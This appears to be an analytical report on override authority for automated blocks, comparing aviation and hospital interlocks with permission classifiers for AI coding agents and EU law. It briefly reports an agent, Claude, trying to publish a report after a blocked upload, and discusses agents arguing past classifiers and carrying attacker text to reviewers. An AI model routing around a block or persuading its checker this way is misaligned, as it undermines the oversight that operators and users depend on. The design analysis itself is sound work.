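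The latest count of lives saved by the automatic ground collision avoidance system is from December 2, 2026. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* quotes the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division as saying that the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin gives the same figures on a page that refers to 2020 as a future date, so the true total may be higher. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. All these figures come from organisations that developed the system, and none comes with a count of the times it took control unnecessarily. Other forces evidently find the record convincing, since Israel is buying the system for its F-16s and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will fit it to two more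 types of aircraft.

### Whether an F-16 pilot can override the recovery

Accounts seem to conflict on whether the pilot can override the system. Lockheed Martin states that the pilot can, while Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot* reports that the system locks the pilot's controls during the recovery.

The history of the tests explains much of the difference. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes an account by Mark Skoog, who worked on an experimental F-16 with an early version of the system. Pilots insisted on keeping final authority, so the test team at first let them override the automatic recovery at any time. The team then found that a pilot who pushed the wrong way for 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of height, so it locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands, which bank the aircraft and turn its nose sideways.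 Pilots could still pull up harder, and they could cancel the recovery completely by pressing a switch on the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

According to Air Force Magazine, a pilot can add to the pull-up and can disable the system in the version that entered service. The first pilot it saved pulled 7 g and recovered higher than the automatic manoeuvre would have. Hobbs and colleagues also list the ability to interrupt a recovery among their generalised requirements. These accounts don't establish whether the fielded aircraft kept the test aircraft's exact force threshold and its locks on roll and yaw.

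The test team's solution prevented a disoriented pilot from accidentally spoiling a recovery but let an alert pilot stop one on purpose. Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to switch the system off helped pilots trust it. Claude Code's requirement that users name the exact action and target serves a similar purpose.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to collide, their systems coordinate to advise one crew to climb and the other to descend.

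Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the sequence in its 2004 report. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller was handling two workstations alone and didn't know what TCAS had advised, so he repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS advice.

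The BFU found that the regulations on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew did not break a clear rule. Procedures published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, left pilots free to use their best judgement to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's operations manual treated air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The two crews therefore had different grounds for deciding whether to follow TCAS or the controller.

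Two Japan Airlines aircraft had already nearly collided in January 2001, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was advising a climb. In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow the advice immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Later TCAS software is also better at detecting when one aircraft isn't complying and reversing the advice to the other.

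TCAS deserved priority over the controller partly because its information was more current. The controller's radar picture updated only every several seconds. More importantly, the two crews had to coordinate. TCAS's advice to one crew is safe only if the other crew doesn't make the same maneuver, so a pilot who follows their own plan instead, even a sensible one, can cause a collision. The controller's plan would also have worked if both crews had followed it, so it mattered most that they obeyed the same source. ICAO chose TCAS, which could still act when the controller had made a mistake.

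### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. The system moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, appeared too large. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

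Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, found in its 2019 final report on the first crash that the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS could push the nose down for up to about ten seconds at a time. The pilot could stop it by pressing a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. It activated more than 20 times in a flight of about 11 minutes.

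The pilots had a lasting override, a pair of switches that cut electric power to the motor that moves the tail. Another crew had used them the previous evening to land the same aircraft safely in Jakarta, but did not mention this in their maintenance report. The pilots of flight 610 had never learned of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of the manuals and training, so they had formal authority over the system but little real authority.

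In the Ethiopian crash, the crew knew about the switches and used them, but the switches also disabled the pilots' own electric control of the tail. At high speed, the crew couldn't move the tail far enough with the manual wheel. Flight data indicate that they turned the electric power back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. If an override also disables controls that people need, they may reverse it before it can help.

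When the US Federal Aviation Administration allowed the MAX to return to service in 2020, it required changes to address all three weaknesses. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts down if they disagree. It acts once for each high-angle event instead of repeatedly. It also can't move the tail farther than a pilot can counter by pulling on the control column. These changes put "do no harm" first, as the design of Auto GCAS had done years earlier.

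### What software agents can borrow

The four systems differed widely in their evidence and in how pilots could overrule them:

| System | Evidence | Time involved | How pilots could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320 landing lock | Weight on the struts, wheel speed | About 5 seconds of withheld reverse thrust | They could not |
| Auto GCAS | Position, terrain map, predicted path | Acts 0.25–0.8 seconds before it is too late | Cancel the recovery |
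| TCAS | Signals exchanged by both aircraft | 36 seconds from advice to collision | Ignore the advice |
| Original MCAS | One angle-of-attack sensor | Up to 10 seconds of nose-down movement at a time | Interrupt it briefly, or cut the power |

A short time limit is a reason to let a machine overrule the pilot only if the machine has good evidence. Auto GCAS had a short time limit and good evidence, while MCAS acted quickly and forcefully on evidence that a second sensor on the same aircraft contradicted.

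Time pressure is also the main argument for letting a machine overrule a person that does not apply to most software agents. An F-16 keeps falling while its pilot thinks, but a coding agent can wait overnight for an answer. A checker can therefore stop an agent from deleting shared branches and leave the decision to the user, an option that Auto GCAS doesn't have. An agent defending a network during an attack is closer to the pilot's position, because delay also does harm.

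Developers can copy the ordering of requirements, but they have to work out for themselves which state is harmless. Auto GCAS becomes inactive when its data may be unreliable, while Claude Code blocks an action when its classifier fails to return a readable verdict. Each default makes sense in its setting, because a trained pilot is usually still flying when Auto GCAS is inactive, whereas an agent without its classifier may have nobody checking it, and a blocked action usually only has to be retried. Withholding an action isn't always the safe choice, though, as the Warsaw accident showed.

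The lesson of the Überlingen collision applies more directly to AI agents. An agent may be subject to a user's instruction, an administrator's rule and a classifier's verdict at once, and whoever runs it should decide in advance which one prevails. But part of the reason for always obeying the collision-avoidance system was that two aircraft had to move in opposite directions. Most blocked commands involve no such coordination, so that reason for denying a person the last word usually doesn't apply.

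Judging by the MAX, an override should last and should switch off only what has gone wrong. Users who must approve the same wrongly blocked deployment script every day have an override that doesn't last. If they leave auto mode to escape the interruptions, they also lose the classifier's protection against everything else. A lasting exception for only that script would meet both conditions, as long as the script doesn't change.

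### Where the analogy with physical interlocks fails

Software has few hazards as well defined as hitting the ground. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a newer F-16 system that makes clear how much a physical interlock needs. Its designers have to supply a model of how the aircraft moves, a function h(x) that is zero or positive whenever the aircraft's state x is within its limits, and a backup manoeuvre such as returning to level flight. Let φ(t, x) be the state after the aircraft has flown the backup manoeuvre for t seconds. The current state counts as safe if

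h(φ(t, x)) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T,

and if at time T the aircraft has reached a condition in which the backup manoeuvre can keep it safe indefinitely.

The prediction is necessary because an aircraft can be within its limits now but certain to break them later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car driving towards a wall. If its strongest braking is one unit, it can stop within a distance d only if its speed is at most √(2d). Above that speed, it will hit the wall even if it brakes as hard as it can. The F-16 system therefore takes control gradually as the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe region. A number λ sets how much control it takes. At 0 the pilot's command passes unchanged, and at 1 the backup manoeuvre replaces it.

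Singletary and colleagues tested the system in 14 scenarios over five flights. In every scenario, it kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, g-force and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. That is a small number of tests, but the physics gives good reason to expect the result to hold more widely, because a pilot can reach the ground only by flying there and the system checks every path. By contrast, when Claude Code's classifier stops an agent from uploading a report to one website, the agent may still have other ways to send it, and the classifier has to recognise each of them.

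The two systems also rely on different kinds of evidence. An F-16's height above the terrain is a physical quantity, and the evidence that a crash is coming gets stronger as the ground gets closer, so waiting until the last moment removes most false alarms. A checker can also wait until the agent is about to run a delete command, but waiting gives it no better evidence of whether the user wanted the branches deleted, which no sensor can measure.

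Agents often lack a reliable backup manoeuvre as well. Rolling level and pulling up is almost always right for an F-16 in a dive, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the data in a worse state than finishing or never starting. Caper's snapshots provide something like a backup manoeuvre, but only for changes inside the workspace.

The last difference is development time. Work on Auto GCAS began in the 1980s, and the system entered service in 2014. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Hobbs and colleagues note that designers in commercial aviation must meet strict safety constraints for any failure expected more than about once in a billion flight hours. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier within weeks and its biology classifier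 within about two months. Such fast revision lets a provider correct mistakes sooner but leaves less time to discover rare ones. Certification can also miss flaws, as when regulators approved the MAX with MCAS relying on a single sensor.

Certification may also stay valid longer for a physical interlock. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can verify such a system once and then change the software it supervises without verifying the interlock again, because its limits don't depend on who or what is flying. The same is true of a policy engine that caps refunds at $500. A classifier may need retesting when the agent's model changes, because the new model can propose unfamiliar commands or describe familiar ones differently, and the error rates measured earlier may no longer apply.

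A spending cap is probably the closest thing in software to a good physical interlock. The limit is a number, the checker can read the balance before the payment, and refusing a payment is usually safe and can be reversed later by a person. The balance still has to be current, and the checker has to cover every way of paying. The branch checker shares only one of these advantages, which is that its refusal is easy to reverse, so the F-16's record is a poor argument for giving it the same authority over a user.

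## Who should be able to override a block

Most blocked software actions can wait for a person to review them, so designers can offer an override. This lets people correct wrongful blocks, but whoever can use the override will sometimes allow an action that the checker was right to stop.

The cost rule extends to this trade. Let p again be the probability that a blocked action is harmful, H the harm it does if it goes ahead, and C the cost of a wrongful block. Suppose the person with the override recovers a share g of the cost of wrongful blocks and releases a share m of the harmful actions. Leaving aside that person's time, the override does more good than harm when

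g(1 − p)C > mpH, which is the same as H/C < (g/m) × (1 − p)/p.

With the branch checker's error rates and one harmful action in 1,000, (1 − p)/p is 4.8. If someone lifts every block without looking, g equals m, so the override helps only when H is below 4.8C. Those are exactly the cases where the checker wasn't worth having. If someone undoes 90% of the damage from wrongful blocks and releases 10% of the harmful actions, the override is worth having until H reaches about 43C. Delay lowers g even when the decision is right, because the wrongful block has already done some of its damage by then.

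### Five arrangements

| Who can lift the block | Errors it corrects | Errors it lets through | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | None that the checker caught | Never |
| The blocked person, who states a reason | Wrongful blocks that the person recognises | Mistaken or dishonest reasons | Seconds |
| The blocked person, if a second person agrees | Wrongful blocks that both recognise | Harm that both overlook | Minutes to hours |
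| The blocked person in an emergency, with review afterwards | Wrongful blocks that can't wait | Misuse, until the review finds it | Seconds, then days for the review |
| An administrator, who changes the rule | Every later block that the faulty rule would cause | Every later harm that only the old rule would have caught | Days or longer |

The one advantage of a block that nobody can lift is that nobody can be persuaded, rushed or tricked into lifting it. This kind of block suits narrow bans on actions that rarely have a legitimate use. Elsewhere, it leaves people with urgent work no choice but to bypass the checker altogether, as many factory workers did with machine guards.

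The blocked person usually knows best what they meant to do and can override the block immediately. Requiring a reason may make them reconsider, and it gives the people who maintain the rule something to study. But giving a reason can easily become a formality, as it did for the doctors who promised to monitor a patient and then didn't. Letting people override their own blocks also fails when they are dishonest, so a misuse filter can't rely on it.

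A second person helps only if they judge independently. Suppose two people each recover 90% of the cost and release 10% of the harm, and their errors are unrelated. Requiring both to agree then recovers 81% of the cost and releases 1% of the harm, and the override is worth having up to about 390C. If the second person simply trusts the first, the shares stay at 90% and 10%, and the rule only adds delay.

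An administrator can correct a faulty rule, such as the airline gate's ban on cabin upgrades, but first has to learn that it is faulty. Many overrides with the same stated reason are probably the best sign. Systems can therefore let users override individual blocks and have administrators use the record of those overrides to fix the rules.

### A trial of a nearly hard stop

The best experiment on these choices took place in two Philadelphia hospitals. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) tested a block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause severe bleeding. The researchers randomly divided 1,981 clinicians, nearly all junior doctors, into two groups.

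Clinicians in one group who ordered the second drug saw a message that the system could not process the order. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes the two ways past this block. A doctor could enter one specific reason for the antibiotic, preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. Anyone with a different reason had to phone the pharmacist, who could take the order outside the computer system. The block was thus a soft stop for one use and a hard stop for all others. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls it a "nearly hard stop" because the way around it was deliberately inconvenient.

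For the other group, the hospitals kept their existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the doctor after seeing both orders. The researchers counted a response as desired if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Doctors gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group.

The two groups in the trial differed in what happened if the doctor did nothing more. Under the old practice, the patient got both drugs unless the doctor withdrew an order, while the new practice withheld the second drug until the doctor made a call or gave the accepted reason. Pharmacists were involved in both groups, so the trial did not compare a machine's judgement with a person's.

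The trial ended in February 2007, less than a month early, because four patients in the group with the block had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Strom said the prescribers probably got distracted and never phoned the pharmacist, HCPLive reports. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four patients was harmed.

The block clearly changed what doctors ordered, but the 57.2% figure doesn't measure how many of them decided correctly. The trial counted a response as desired if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so it would have included a doctor who meant to phone the pharmacist and forgot. The short window may also have understated how well the old practice worked, since a pharmacist's call could have changed an order after the ten minutes had passed.

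At the other group's rate, doctors would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. By this rough estimate, the block stopped 85 more orders. It also delayed treatment for four patients, or one for every 21 additional orders stopped. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled. In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital judged that going without the antibiotic was riskier for the patients who needed it than taking the combination.

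Nobody had predicted this. The hospitals' ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block was so clearly beneficial that it would be wrong to deny it to half the clinicians. The hospitals later dropped the block and went back to phone calls from pharmacists. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, some for good reason.

Strom suggested making the process simpler. The software could, for example, have sent the blocked order to the pharmacist automatically, which would have kept the second person's judgement and removed the step that doctors forgot. An agent's operator faces the same problem when nobody reviews a block overnight and a pause meant to last ten minutes becomes a refusal. Someone has to be responsible for unresolved blocks.

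### What other hospital studies add

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) systematically reviewed hard stops and found only four studies that compared them directly with soft stops. Hard stops worked better in three of them. The review also lists studies in which clinicians worked around the block or patients waited longer for care, so the Philadelphia delays were not an isolated case.

There is more evidence on prescribing alerts in general, but it is weaker. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies from 2009 onwards and some earlier ones, and 58 of them (84.1%) reported better prescribing. Eight of the 13 randomised trials reported an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with other designs. Most of those 56 compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and only 12 allowed for seasonal changes. The gap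 between the randomised trials and the other studies suggests that weaker designs make alerts look more effective than they are.

Only 11 of the studies followed what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter hospital stay. All four studies of passive alerts, which need no response from the doctor, reported better prescribing, but four studies are too few to rank passive alerts against alerts that interrupt. A hospital can therefore expect a binding block to change prescribing more than a dismissible one, but it has much less reason to be sure that patients will do better.

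ISMP, an American medication safety organisation, recommends in *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds in the acute care setting* (2023) that hospitals include physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops, to reduce workarounds. Before the Philadelphia trial, doctors could have pointed out that the antibiotic has urgent uses besides the one on the form.

### Emergency powers in law

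Some laws let people break rules first and explain later. The US flight rule *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, published in the eCFR, makes the pilot the final authority on operating the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any general flight rule "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot doesn't need anyone's consent, but must send the aviation authority a written report if it asks for one.

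Under the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), part of the US aviation authority's manual for pilots, a pilot who departs from an air traffic controller's clearance must notify the controller as soon as possible and get an amended clearance. The controller keeps other aircraft apart on the assumption that everyone follows their clearances, so the controller has to know at once when somebody doesn't.

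Nuclear reactor operators have a narrower power. A reactor's licence contains technical specifications, which set limits on how the plant may run. According to the eCFR, the company that holds the licence may depart from them if all of these conditions hold:

- There is an emergency, and the action is reasonable.
- Protecting public health and safety requires the action immediately.
- No permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.
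- A licensed senior operator approves the action before anyone takes it.

The company must then notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as soon as practical and within one hour of any departure from the technical specifications. The NRC described its original proposal as a clarification of the regulations, so that a licence condition would not prevent an action the public needed. Its newer rules for reactors, in the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, keep the same test but let a less senior category of licensed operator approve the departure at some plants.

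The reactor rule allows emergency access but requires a second person to approve it. Approval can be quick because that person is on the plant's own staff, and the regulator, which might take hours to reach a view, is told afterwards. A pilot, by contrast, may have no colleague to ask. The phrase "immediately apparent" also means that operators are judged on the options they could see at the time, not on those an inquiry found months later.

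Review after the fact can't undo a harmful override, so it works mainly by deterring bad ones and exposing bad rules. Deterrence requires that the reviewer can identify the person and that the person has something to lose. Pilots and reactor operators can lose their licences, and a company's engineers can lose their jobs. An anonymous user of a public model can open another account, so emergency access is a poor fit for misuse filters. It is also a poor fit where a single wrongful override could be catastrophic, unless somebody else has to approve it, as at a reactor.

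The Warsaw accident showed that a legal right to override a system does not release a physical lock, so designers who want an emergency override have to build one into the checker. If an agent is repairing a security hole at night, for example, the override could let the engineer on duty release commands on one server for an hour. It could also alert a colleague immediately and list the commands for review the next morning. If engineers use the override every week, the blocked work is routine and an administrator should change the rule.

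### Whose rule prevails in agent software

Agent software often receives rules from several people, and its order of precedence decides whose rules override the others. In GitLab, the owner of a group, which is a collection of projects, can let a tool run freely, require the user's approval for it, or block it. Project maintainers can set their own rule for the same tool, but it must be at least as strict as the group's.

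Letting projects tighten their group's rules but not loosen them stops a hurried project team from weakening a company rule. It also keeps the people who first notice a wrongful block from lifting it. If a group denies a tool that one project needs, the group's owner has to loosen the rule for every project, and each of the others must then tighten it again to keep its protection. A more flexible design would let the owner grant one project an exception with an expiry date.

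If GitLab's service keeps failing to retrieve the rules, the agent gets no tools. GitLab's documentation is inconsistent about tools for which nobody has set a rule. According to its table of defaults, tools that write or delete require approval, but according to a later passage, any tool without a rule is allowed to run. Administrators who rely on the approval step should set it explicitly.

Anthropic ranks rules mainly by type. An administrator's centrally managed deny rules come first. Inside the classifier, the order is:

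1. A hard denial blocks the action, whatever the user wants.
2. A soft denial blocks it unless an exception or the user's intent applies.
3. A written exception overrides a matching soft denial.
4. An explicit request for exactly this action overrides any soft denial that remains.

Developers can add entries to each of these lists but can't remove the ones their organisation has set. But exceptions outrank soft denials, so a developer's personal exception can override the organisation's soft denial. Anthropic warns administrators that the combined lists are not a hard policy boundary. Only a managed deny rule binds developers in every mode.

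Exceptions should come from people, not from the material the agent works on. The classifier ignores any exceptions stored in the project's own folder, because otherwise a downloaded project could include its own permissions. A rule about job titles would leave this gap open, since anyone who can edit the file that holds the exceptions can in practice override a block.

Anthropic's advice for overriding a wrongful block depends on how long the user needs the override to last. If the agent will need a blocked destination throughout a task, the user should add it to the list of trusted systems. If the user never wants to review a particular command again, they should write an exception. For a single action, they can state their intention in the next message and let the agent retry. After several blocks, Claude Code also offers to draft a description of the user's systems from the project's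 files and recent commands, which the user accepts or discards as a whole.

A lasting rule that lets a command skip the classifier also covers later uses that the rule's author never considered, and a harmless-looking command can become destructive when the agent changes one detail. Anthropic provides a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier despite such rules, though this delays each command. It is safer to give the classifier the exception as evidence than to let the command skip the classifier.

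### Whether an agent may contest a block

An agent contests a block by giving reasons or evidence to someone who could lift it, which means allowing the action to go ahead. GitLab's agents can neither contest nor lift a block after a user rejects a tool call. They receive a rejection signal and may try something else or stop. In Claude Code, the agent can ask the user for permission but cannot approve its own retry. The user can usually approve it by asking for the exact action in a message or by marking it in the list of denials.

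One reason to let agents contest blocks is that blocks are often wrong, as five out of six are in the worked example. The agent may also have information that the checker lacks. Much of the trouble in Ji and colleagues' stress test came from jobs whose owner the agent could look up but the classifier couldn't. An agent could have resolved those cases by pointing to the ownership record. Contested blocks would also give administrators a list of suspected errors, including those that no user was awake to notice. An agent that can't object can only give up or try another approach, which may be worse, as when Claude tried to publish a report after an upload failed.

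However, an agent that oversteps has often misread the request, and its defence of the action would repeat the mistake. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier for this reason. The agent's argument can also carry text planted by an attacker to the reviewer. Each contest also gives a harmful action another chance to get through. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and evaluates a second attempt independently, one automatic reconsideration raises that chance from 17% to 31%. As the number of contests grew, human reviewers would have less time for each one.

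Most of these objections apply to an agent's attempts to persuade the reviewer, but not to evidence the reviewer can check. The designer could let an agent cite a record, such as a job number, for the reviewer to look up in a system the agent can't alter. Codex's reviewing agent can already make such read-only checks. The designer can let the agent contest each block once and keep the action on hold until the contest is decided. For irreversible actions, a person should decide, because a second verdict from the same model is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

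With those limits, the agent can contest a block but not lift it. If the reviewer grants every contest unread, however, the agent can in effect lift blocks, much as users gave up control by approving prompts reflexively. A deployer can test for this by mixing in a few contests that defend harmful actions and counting how many the reviewer refuses.

### Notice, reasons, appeal and verified access

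People blocked by a misuse filter can't have the same override as people blocked by their own coding tool, but they can have other protections. The first is notice, because people can't object to a block they don't know about, as the dispute over Fable 5's hidden restriction showed. The notice also has to distinguish a block from a technical failure. Claude Code gives coding agents different messages when the classifier has classified an action as unsafe and when it has returned no usable result.

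Explaining a block is harder, since a detailed explanation could help someone get past the filter. Naming the category reveals much less, and it lets users report obvious mistakes, such as a question about a blood test being classified as pathogen research. Users have nothing specific to dispute if they are told only that their request broke a policy.

An appeal sends the case to someone who can review it afresh. This works well for requests the filter misclassified, such as the blood test, because the reviewer can recognise the error from the text. It works badly for requests the provider meant to block, because the reviewer will know no more about the sender than the filter did.

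Verified access deals with that second problem by checking the person in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for cybersecurity work. The check is slow, but it happens only once, and every later request goes through at normal speed. That helps a professional far more than having to win a separate appeal each time. A provider can restrict the access to one field, so a verified network tester gets no extra help with biology. Verification also makes later review more effective, because a verified user is identifiable and has access to lose.

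Verified access doesn't stop misuse by people who pass the check or by anyone who takes over their accounts. It also favours people whose employers can vouch for them over students, independent researchers and people in countries where the provider can't easily check documents. A provider that offers only verification leaves these people subject to the broad filter, so it still needs an appeals process for the filter's obvious mistakes.

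Providers can learn from appeals, but they shouldn't treat the share of appeals they grant as the filter's error rate, because some people with harmless requests won't appeal and some with harmful ones will. Reviewing a random sample of blocks as well would show errors that no one appealed.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. The article also requires a form of the second-person rule for most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

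These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It will apply from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

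Being able to block actions does not by itself put a general misuse filter or a classifier that reviews a programmer's shell commands on either list. A hospital's drug checker could fall under Annex I if it uses AI and counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. Even then, Article 14 gives the override to whoever the deployer assigns to oversee the system, who may be the doctor or a pharmacist. A patient or job applicant affected by the decision gets no right to override it, though Article 86 lets people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions ask the deployer to explain the system's part in them.

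The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018, gives rights directly to the person affected by an automated decision. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's explicit consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome.

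A company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person at the end of an automated process. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an employee who approves every verdict of a checker may not count as human intervention. One refused chatbot request will seldom have a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply, but the loss of an account that someone's livelihood depends on is more likely to qualify.

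The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, comes closest to a general right of appeal. Companies that store information for users must explain their reasons when they remove or restrict it, or suspend an account, because they consider the content illegal or against their terms. They must also disclose any use of automation. Larger online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision. They can't decide those complaints by automation alone, and users can take the dispute to a certified outside body.

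Lawmakers wrote these duties for posts, listings and videos. The complaint procedure probably doesn't cover most blocked requests, because a prompt that a filter stops before the model answers is not clearly stored content, and a private conversation is not public. For now, a biologist in the EU whose question is rerouted to a weaker model depends largely on whatever appeal the provider chooses to offer.
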